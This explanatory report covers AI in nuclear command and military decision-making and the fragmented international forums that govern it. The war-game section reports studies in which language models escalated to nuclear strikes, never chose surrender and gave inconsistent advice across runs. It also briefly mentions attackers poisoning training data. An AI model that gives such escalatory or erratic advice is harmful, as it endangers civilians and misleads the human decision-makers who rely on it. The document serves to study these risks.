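# International governance of military and nuclear AI: why it is fragmented and what agreement between two powers could change

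## How is AI used in military and nuclear systems, and what could go wrong?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as sorting satellite images, steering a drone, picking out a target or drafting advice for a commander. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All of them depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. AI is moving into some of these systems and many adjacent ones. Governments discuss military AI in several international forums, but none of these can set rules for NC3 with all nine states taking part.

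Public debate often conflates three uses of AI. The first is a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, which no government says it wants. The second, decision support, is much closer to present practice: AI advises the people who decide by flagging a launch, ranking options or summarising intelligence. The third is AI with no nuclear role, in a conventional missile, a submarine-hunting drone or a piece of malware, which may still hit an adversary's nuclear forces because those forces share bases, cables and satellites with non-nuclear systems. A promise that only humans will order a launch rules out the first use but does not restrict the other two.

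### From sensor to missile

A nuclear decision passes through roughly six stages: sensing, warning assessment, advice, decision, transmission and delivery. Much of the detail is secret, and states define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 study by Su, Wan and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the term in China refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning and directing forces.

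**Sensing.** Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars pick up missiles once they rise above the horizon. Militaries have used automation at this stage for decades. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, is newer here, and there is little evidence of its use. Su and colleagues report that many nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, but that nobody has yet connected it directly to the warning networks that would support a very fast launch.

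**Warning assessment.** Officers must then judge whether a signal means an attack. The United States, for example, looks for agreement between several independent sensors. Software could compare data from these sensors much faster than a person can, and analysts expect states to use it for this. Most public information on the subject comes from analysts rather than governments.

The strongest evidence of real use is in advice to leaders, and it comes from outside the nuclear field. Axios (2026) reported in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* that the US military used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during the January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that xAI had agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. Neither report describes a language model in a nuclear command post, but staff who use such a tool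 to draft options in one kind of crisis could easily use it in another.

**Decision.** A head of state or a very small group decides whether to use nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders can tell, no state has an AI that makes this decision by itself, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will continue to make it.

**Transmission.** Orders travel as authenticated codes over cable, radio and satellite. The best-known automated system in nuclear history, the Soviet Perimeter system, was built for this stage. It entered service in 1985, and Western writers nicknamed it the "Dead Hand". It was meant to guarantee retaliation if a strike killed the leadership. According to retired Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the General Staff failed, launch authority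 would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. By the same accounts, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it. Perimeter used fixed rules, not AI in today's sense. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service.

**Delivery.** Missiles have long steered themselves, but AI may improve their target recognition, navigation and evasion of missile defences. The nearest public example involves conventional weapons. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in the fighting of May 2025, and a Pakistani analyst whom Su and colleagues cite says the missiles carried AI-based guidance and target recognition.

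### How a mistake could happen

The oldest danger is a false warning. In September 1983, the partly automated Soviet satellite system Oko reported that American intercontinental missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alert to be a malfunction, in part because it showed only a handful of missiles.

More accurate warning software would help less than one might expect, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a program checks the sky once a minute and errs once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the program would raise a false alarm about every two years, while no warning system has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack. An officer who sees an alert should therefore begin by doubting it, whatever accuracy the manufacturer claims. Engineers also have only a few nuclear crises from which to train a model, so they must fill the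 gap with simulations or general text. Su and colleagues also point out that fear of the opposite error, missing a stealthy strike, gives a military a motive to automate faster and more widely.

Short decision times make these risks worse. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them on the ground. The United States keeps that option, outside observers describe Russia's posture in similar terms, and Washington suspects China of moving towards it. Neighbouring states have even less time. One of the BrahMos strikes of May 2025 hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. That figure comes from one side of the conflict, but even if the true figure was several times longer,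 it would leave little time for officials to confer, and a military in that position has a strong reason to let software assess incoming missiles.

People under such pressure tend to accept what the machine recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can develop over years of routine, until operators mistake the computer's suggestion for their own judgement. Many AI systems add to the problem because they are opaque, and an officer who cannot see why a program reached its answer has little basis for challenging it.

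An attacker could also tamper with the chain directly by, for example, corrupting a model's training data, breaking into the network that feeds the model or disabling satellites. Officers in the victim's command post might be unable to tell an intruder who only wanted to read conventional military traffic from one preparing a nuclear strike.

The slowest-moving danger is that AI could help a state find and destroy its rival's second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on these forces, which hide at sea or keep moving on land. AI is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of sensor data, which is roughly what hunting for a submarine requires. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, warn that AI could improve both the tracking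 of mobile launchers and the guidance of the conventional missiles that would destroy them. A state that doubts its missiles will survive is under more pressure to fire them early. In 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia feared for their mobile launchers. A 2024 paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for truck-mounted missiles because better sensors and AI might expose US submarines. Neither source shows that anyone can find a whole submarine fleet today, but a state that fears this capability may start building more missiles long before it exists.

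These dangers can make one another worse, as in the following hypothetical crisis. Northland and Southland are nuclear-armed rivals whose missiles can reach each other's territory in about 20 minutes.

- **Minute 0.** Southland fires a dozen conventional missiles at a Northland air base. The base's communications hub also carries traffic for Northland's nuclear forces, which Southland's planners do not know.
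- **Minute 3.** Northland's satellites register the launches. A program that engineers trained mostly on simulated attacks labels them a probable nuclear strike.
- **Minute 5.** The radar that could confirm or contradict this stops sending data. Southland had planted malware to blind Northland's air defences, and it has spread.
- **Minute 8.** A language model condenses the reports into one page for the president. The alert and the silent radar stand next to each other, and the page offers no innocent explanation for either.
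- **Minute 10.** Northland sends its mobile missiles out of their garages so as not to lose them.
- **Minute 12.** Image-recognition software on Southland's drones spots the launchers on the road. Southland's generals conclude that Northland is preparing to fire first, and raise their own alert.
- **Minute 14.** Northland's president has perhaps three minutes in which an order would still reach the silos in time.

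People make every decision in this story, and a pledge that only humans may order nuclear use would hold from beginning to end.

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Researchers can test, at least crudely, what a language model would advise at minute 8. Two American studies from 2024 established the approach. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China war game that had no nuclear options, and found that the models were more aggressive.

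*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the King's College London study that made headlines, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional superpowers loosely modelled on the Cold War. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven scenarios. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. It chose from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, which also had hidden scores, including 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for a limited nuclear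 strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Once a player had reached the nuclear rungs, the program raised its chosen action by one to three rungs 5 to 15% of the time to imitate accidents. Only that player knew when this had happened.

Newspapers and websites reduced the result to a single number. Axios wrote that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the figure to threats in its headline but quoted Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons. The confusion starts in the paper, which uses 95% for both. In the results, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and Payne adds there that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common". In a later passage on the nuclear taboo,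 it is the share of games with at least some tactical use.

Both can be true, since 20 games out of 21 is 95% whichever event is counted. Individual models crossed the tactical threshold less often: Claude in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne also counts any score of 450 or above as tactical use, although two rungs in that range, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities, with no detonation. A player who went straight to either threat would be counted as having used a weapon, and an accident could turn a threat at 350 into a strike at 450. Nuclear use was common in these games, and in nearly all of them at least one side reached the part of the ladder where it begins, but 95% is better read as an upper limit on nuclear use than as a measurement of it. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice.

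Other results matter more for anyone considering such a model as an adviser. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing badly. Nuclear moves, including signals, made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline but only 17% of the time in games without one, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem like the cautious model.

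The games' design also encouraged escalation, though. Players won by gaining territory, and the side that escalated further gained more of it. Threats of strategic attack earned their full value only after a player had crossed the nuclear threshold. In one scenario, players were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". No humans played the same games for comparison. Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario it came with.

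A much larger test had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in between 8 and 22%, depending on the model.

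GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap. Some of the gap arises because a low chance of nuclear use per decision can add up to a high one over a long crisis. An average game in Payne's tournament ran to nearly 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. Real decisions in a crisis are far from independent, and this presumably accounts for the rest of the gap, along with the deadlines and the scoring.

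The benchmark's more troubling finding is that models answer inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options. In escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in doctrine or something the models absorbed in training, and the benchmark's design cannot separate the two. The benchmark also has no human baseline, uses only English, and asks one multiple-choice question at a time, which is not how a staff would use such a tool. Still, the results suggest that a president might receive different advice if an aide ran the same prompt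 again.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Many officials and some scholars think these worries are misplaced. They point out that nobody proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear war, and Axios quotes Payne himself as saying, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." Leaders also have excellent reasons to keep that power, because a machine that could start a war without them would threaten their rule and their lives.

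This argument is a persuasive answer to the fear of a machine that launches weapons on its own. Perimeter is a partial exception, from a time when Soviet leaders feared a strike that would leave nobody alive to give the order. The argument does not cover advisory tools, however. Payne also said in the same interview that militaries already use models to advise human strategists and will do so more.

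The better argument for AI is that it could make warning safer. People also misread screens, especially when they are tired. Software that compares satellite, radar and other data within seconds could expose a faulty sensor and give leaders minutes they would otherwise spend waiting for analysis. In the invented crisis, a good program might have flagged at minute 3 that a dozen missiles heading for one air base would be an unusual way to start a nuclear war.

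That benefit depends less on the software than on how governments use the time it saves. The risk of a mistaken launch falls if they use it to make a telephone call or a second check, but if they trust the faster warning enough to adopt launch on warning, they may have less opportunity to question an alert than before. Greater accuracy, too, helps only if officers still feel free to disbelieve an alert. There is no public record of AI in nuclear warning that could show whether it raises or lowers the risk, so both the hope and the fear rest on analogy with other systems.

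### What "human control" can mean

Human control requires a person, not a machine, to make a given decision. Nearly everyone in the debate supports it. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan found that state efforts on AI in nuclear weapons all centre on keeping a "human in the loop", but that how much control this requires is still unsettled.

The narrowest reading of human control requires only that a person give the order to use nuclear weapons. It puts no limit on using software to detect, classify, recommend and transmit. The statement agreed by the American and Chinese presidents in 2024 fits this reading because it refers to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2022 paper by the United States, the United Kingdom and France goes further and calls for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. "Informing" could cover both the program that labels a detected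 launch and the one that writes the president's briefing, but the three governments did not list which actions they regard as critical.

People also disagree about what role a person should have in the system's decisions. A system with a human *in* the loop waits for approval before it acts, while one with a human *on* the loop acts unless somebody stops it. In a crisis of a few minutes, the second arrangement may amount to no control at all. "Meaningful human control" is a stricter standard than either. The term comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. People who use it usually want the person to understand what the system is doing, have time to think and be able to refuse.

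Northland's president passes the narrow test at minute 14 because she makes the decision. Whether the wider test is met depends on whether anyone checked the classifier and the summary before they reached her, and the "meaningful" test depends on whether three minutes and a single page allow her to exercise real judgement. Su and colleagues found that states have not yet clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight, so two governments can sign the same sentence about human control while automating very different parts of the chain.

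## Which international forums deal with military AI, and what has each produced?

Since 2023, governments have agreed on many statements about human control and responsible use, in forums that differ in who attends and how they decide. Three of these forums cover military AI in general: the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and a voluntary declaration launched by the United States. In a fourth, narrower forum, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. They decide by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), they agreed on 21 November 2026 to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally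 binding.

Much military AI falls outside those talks because it is not a weapon. For example, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used software called the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Maven supports decisions, and the people who order the strikes must still obey international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern the conduct of war. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* (Pearson) argues that these duties require human judgement whatever the technology, but become hard to apply once algorithms filter the targets. The treaties do not mention AI, and much of the work in the broader forums aims to settle how they apply to tools like Maven.

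### The General Assembly

All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, whose First Committee deals with disarmament and international security. The committee votes on draft resolutions in October and November, and the full Assembly normally votes on them again in December. A majority is enough, so no state has a veto. Members often disagree. In 2025 the committee adopted 63 drafts, only 14 of them without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolutions are recommendations, so a government takes on no legal duty by voting for one. But UN staff must write the reports and organise the meetings that the Assembly orders.

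The Netherlands and South Korea brought the first resolution on AI in the military domain to the committee in 2024. It encouraged states to address the technology's opportunities and dangers at every level, from national policy to global talks. The dangers it listed included an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of military AI to armed groups. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against. The UN secretary-general followed with a report on the subject in June 2025.

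The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against its successor in the First Committee on 6 November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the vote as 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports 163 in favour and the same five against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The American delegation said the text risked "creating a global governance regime". The full General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstaining.

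The resolution passed despite Washington's reversal, and by Klare's count the number of votes in favour did not fall. But four of the five states that voted against it have nuclear weapons, including the United States and Russia. The other five nuclear-armed states, including China, neither opposed it nor abstained.

The most practical step in resolution 80/58 was the Assembly's order for a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page for the event, it was open to all member and observer states, international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and industry. The office had to write a factual summary for the First Committee. The summary is a modest product because delegates do not have to negotiate or approve it, as they would a declaration, and appearing in it does not commit anyone to anything.

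The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and Klare describes it as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Experts briefed the delegates on automatic targeting systems, such as Maven, and on software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for informed judgement and make civilian deaths and unintended escalation more likely. Most of the discussion was about conventional war, though some delegates also raised nuclear command.

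In a session on remedies, proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. The delegates discussed Maven, which US forces had just used in Iran, but the United States did not attend. The delegates largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the following months preparing next steps for the General Assembly.

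Those next steps reached the First Committee in the autumn. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an announcement on the South Korean government's website, reports that the UN had adopted the Korean-Dutch text for the third year in a row. In early November, when the announcement appeared, this would be the committee's vote, with the full Assembly's still to come. The announcement lists "structured dialogue" as a keyword, which may mean that the sponsors want more regular talks to follow the one-off Geneva meeting. It also calls the text the UN's only resolution on military uses of AI, although the Assembly adopted a separate one on AI in nuclear command in December 2025.

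The Security Council could go further than the Assembly because its decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France can each veto them. When the Council discussed AI in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of the technology, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). With the two countries so far apart, the Council is unlikely to adopt a binding text.

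### The REAIM summits

The REAIM summits began outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, with Singapore as a partner, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. The summits resemble large conferences as much as diplomatic meetings. About 2,000 people came to The Hague, including officials, soldiers, academics, campaigners and company staff, and the programme had room for about 35 breakout sessions and 20 demonstrations of AI systems.

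Each summit ends with an outcome document, which only governments can endorse. There is no vote, and a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it. This avoids the deadlocks of a consensus forum, but it also lets the states with the most advanced military AI opt out without penalty. The documents have no legal force, and they typically contain commitments that few governments would openly reject, such as using AI in compliance with international humanitarian law.

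In The Hague, 57 states endorsed the *Call to Action*, according to Mahmoud Javadi and Michal Onderco, writing for the European Leadership Network in 2024. It set out nine actions, most of which concerned sharing knowledge and good practice among governments, researchers and industry. In Seoul, more than 60 states endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, including the United States but not China. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of the 85 countries participating in A Coruña endorsed *Pathways to Action*, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel all declined. The *Call to Action* is therefore the only one of the three documents that both the United States and China have endorsed.

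The drop from over 60 endorsements to 35 has no single agreed explanation. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, published shortly after the summit, attribute it to the upheaval in American foreign policy. They argue that governments unsure where they will stand with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The content may also have contributed. Hiebert describes *Pathways to Action* as an attempt to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice, and ministries usually examine practical commitments more closely than general ones. The American and Chinese delegations were also much smaller than they had been in Seoul, so their interest had fallen before anyone had to decide about the text.

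Some of the ideas in *Pathways to Action* came from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a group of experts that grew out of the Hague summit. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, acts as its secretariat. The commission was meant to clarify what military AI is and work out how armed forces could develop and use it responsibly. It published its report in September 2025.

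According to Hiebert's summary, the commission recommended that military AI comply with international law and that identifiable people be responsible for it during design, testing and use. A commander who orders a strike based on Maven's output would therefore share responsibility with those who tested the program and accepted it for service. The commission also wanted states to bar AI from authorising nuclear strikes, set up a permanent multilateral dialogue on military AI, and support a network of specialists who could spread knowledge and train others. It has no authority over governments, so its recommendations take effect only if states adopt them.

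Commentators disagree about whether the summits are still worth holding without the great powers. Horowitz and Kahn think they are, and point out that middle powers started the process. They see REAIM as one of the few places where UN diplomats, who tend to concentrate on restrictions, talk to armed forces, which want to know how to use AI safely. Countries with little experience of military AI could also learn there how others test and oversee it. Hiebert wants the middle powers to write a code of conduct now so that it is ready when the military powers see its value. Pearson, however, asks what such agreements can achieve in practice while the most powerful states openly ignore them.

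The two sides have different goals. If thirty-five governments follow the same testing and training standards, they may well have fewer accidents and can fight alongside one another more easily. But this cannot make a crisis between the United States and China safer if neither country applies the standards.

### The Political Declaration

On the last day of the Hague summit, the United States published its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Javadi and Onderco write that the organisers had not expected it. The *Call to Action* does not mention the declaration, apparently because its drafters did not want to lose China's endorsement.

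The two documents have similar aims but work differently. REAIM collects endorsements around a summit and involves companies and universities, while the declaration is only for states, which can join at any time. By January 2024, 51 states had joined, including every member of the European Union. The declaration is also more detailed than the *Call to Action*. It defines military AI broadly enough to include decision support. Under its ten measures, governments should, among other things, ensure that their systems can be used lawfully, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, test them, train their operators, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

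Maven falls well within this definition, and the United States, which uses it, wrote the declaration. But each state that endorses the declaration is the only judge of whether it has kept its own commitments. The text gives other governments no right to see test results or to complain if the tests never took place.

Opinions of the declaration differed from the start. Its supporters considered it the most thorough set of confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms) that states had yet agreed on for military AI. Javadi and Onderco saw it mainly as a way for Washington to build a coalition around its own views and put pressure on China. They preferred REAIM because it was open to more participants and less tied to US-China rivalry, but they thought neither initiative could produce global rules.

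There are only indirect signs of the declaration's current standing in Washington. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn described training and advice for other countries as work "previously done" under the declaration and suggested that REAIM take over some of it. A month earlier, according to Hiebert, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to find and remove "bureaucratic barriers" to its use of AI. The order does not necessarily contradict the declaration, since a barrier could be a redundant form or a safety review of the kind the declaration asks for. Together with the American vote at the UN and the refusal to endorse the document in A Coruña, these signs suggest that the declaration still exists but the US government no longer promotes it. Because the declaration creates no legal obligations, Washington can neglect it without withdrawing.

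### Why civilian AI rules do not help

Existing binding rules on AI were deliberately written to exclude the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which Pearson calls the most comprehensive AI regulation to date, exempts defence and national security. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so the same technology can be covered in one setting and exempt in another. According to American press reports that Hiebert cites, US forces used the language model Claude within Maven during the Iran campaign. The AI Act applies if Anthropic sells Claude to a European bank, but it would not apply if a European army bought a version for military use alone.

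European lawmakers gave two reasons for this in the act's preamble. National security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU's founding treaties, and public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason would be more convincing if states were making such law, but the CCW parties have not agreed that their planned accord should be legally binding.

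In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty is also open to countries outside Europe, including some of those that matter most for military AI, and the United States signed it. However, Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty's scope. The drafters had little choice, because the organisation's 1949 statute excludes the subject.

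In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies whose mandates also cover only non-military AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's effects, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to regulate it. The panel might otherwise have studied, for instance, how often image-recognition software mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher, which would be useful to both armed forces and campaigners. Under its mandate, it can study that software only in civilian settings.

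Governments readily accept this division even when they agree on little else, as a vote in November 2026 showed. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, submitted a draft resolution on AI to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. The draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. According to CNews, it expressly excludes military uses.

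The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026), though CNews and other Russian outlets put the abstentions at 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour (Nakanune.ru, *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ*, 2026). The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, the European Union said it pre-empted the results of a separate UN process, and Canada objected to the procedure. None of the objections EconoTimes describes concerned the exclusion of military uses. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

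Russia opposed the 2024 and 2025 resolutions on military AI, but within weeks of the First Committee's latest vote on the subject, it sponsored a UN text on civilian AI. The United States voted against both the civilian draft and the 2025 military resolution, so its objections to UN work on AI extend beyond military uses.

As of late November 2026, the forums compare as follows.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Latest output | Legal force |
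|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Third resolution on AI in the military domain, autumn 2026 | None for states; gives tasks to UN staff |
| UN informal exchange in Geneva | States, international organisations, academics, campaigners, industry | Takes no decisions | Meeting of June 2026, with a factual summary by UN staff | None |
| UN Security Council | 15 members, five with a veto | Nine votes and no veto | Debate of September 2026 | Can bind all UN members, but a debate does not |
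| REAIM | 85 countries in 2026, plus experts and companies | Each government chooses whether to endorse | *Pathways to Action*, February 2026, 35 endorsements | None |
| Political Declaration | 51 states by January 2024 | Each government chooses whether to join | Ten measures, 2023 | None |
| CCW | 128 parties | Consensus | Agreement of November 2026 to work towards an accord by 2028 | The treaty binds its parties, but has no rules specific to autonomous weapons |
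| EU AI Act | 27 EU members | EU legislation | Act of 2024 | Binding; exempts defence and national security |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that ratify it | Each state chooses whether to ratify | Convention of 2024 | Binding on its parties; excludes national defence |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; governments in the dialogue | Makes no rules | Assessments and meetings on civilian AI | None; non-military uses only |
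| UN General Assembly, Second Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Russian-sponsored draft, November 2026 | None; non-military uses only |

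## Why have the talks on autonomous weapons not produced a treaty?

The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, long before the other forums took up military AI. By September 2026 they had agreed on a working definition and on a list of things such weapons must not do. They have not agreed to negotiate a treaty, because the consensus rule lets any one of them block negotiations and several of the states that build these weapons do not want new law.

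An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensor readings match a stored description of its targets, so the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. For example, a munition that circles until it picks up an enemy radar signal and then dives at the source can run on simple fixed rules.

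### From mandate to protocol

The CCW dates from 1980 and consists of a short general treaty and separate protocols, most of which restrict one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. States that join choose which protocols to accept. All the protocols concern conventional weapons, so a new one on autonomous weapons would not apply to nuclear forces.

The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. Either meeting can give a written mandate to the Group of Governmental Experts, where delegates from the parties work on autonomous weapons. The group reports back, and the parties decide whether to negotiate a protocol, ask for more work or stop. A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, but every step before ratification requires consensus.

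The wording of a mandate limits what the group may do, so diplomats can spend a night negotiating a few words. At the 2021 review conference, the parties agreed only to continue their discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). In 2023 they told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature, and to report to the next review conference in 2026. Elements are building blocks for a later text, and an instrument can be anything from a treaty to a voluntary code.

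Campaigners saw the 2023 mandate as a way to avoid a decision. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had just called for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) complained that the parties responded with a plan to work until 2026 without negotiating one. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* argued that the mandate's cautious wording gave "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations".

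### The experts' "elements"

The group met for ten days a year. Its chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a treaty from this draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of its members.

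GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, gives the most detailed public picture of the elements. It defines lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if its users employ it only to destroy objects. Delegates had argued at length over the word "identify", which an earlier draft did not contain. Adding it narrows the definition, because a weapon must perform three functions by itself instead of two.

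In UN drafts, square brackets mark words that states have not yet accepted. In December 2025 only one pair remained, around an opening phrase that limited the definition to the scope of the CCW and the purpose of the elements. That phrase would make it easier for governments to argue that the definition has no force in other forums. Delegates had accepted the rest provisionally, on the understanding that no part would be final until all of it was agreed.

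The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that inherently cause unnecessary suffering, or that otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It forbids attacks on civilians. It also bars states from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the few they need for training and countermeasures. Much of this repeats existing law. The most useful prohibition covers weapons whose effects their users cannot "anticipate and limit" as the law requires. A military lawyer can apply that test to a particular piece of software before a commander deploys it.

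Under the draft, all other autonomous weapons would remain legal but need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For a drone that hunts tanks, for example, commanders would limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes. They would make sure the drone could not significantly change its own mission by learning in flight, and somebody could deactivate it in time. Before buying the drone, the state would review whether its use was lawful, test it in realistic simulations, train the operators and take steps against automation bias. Afterwards, it would investigate any incident that might have broken the law. For many of these measures, the draft uses the word "should", which is weaker than the language of the prohibitions.

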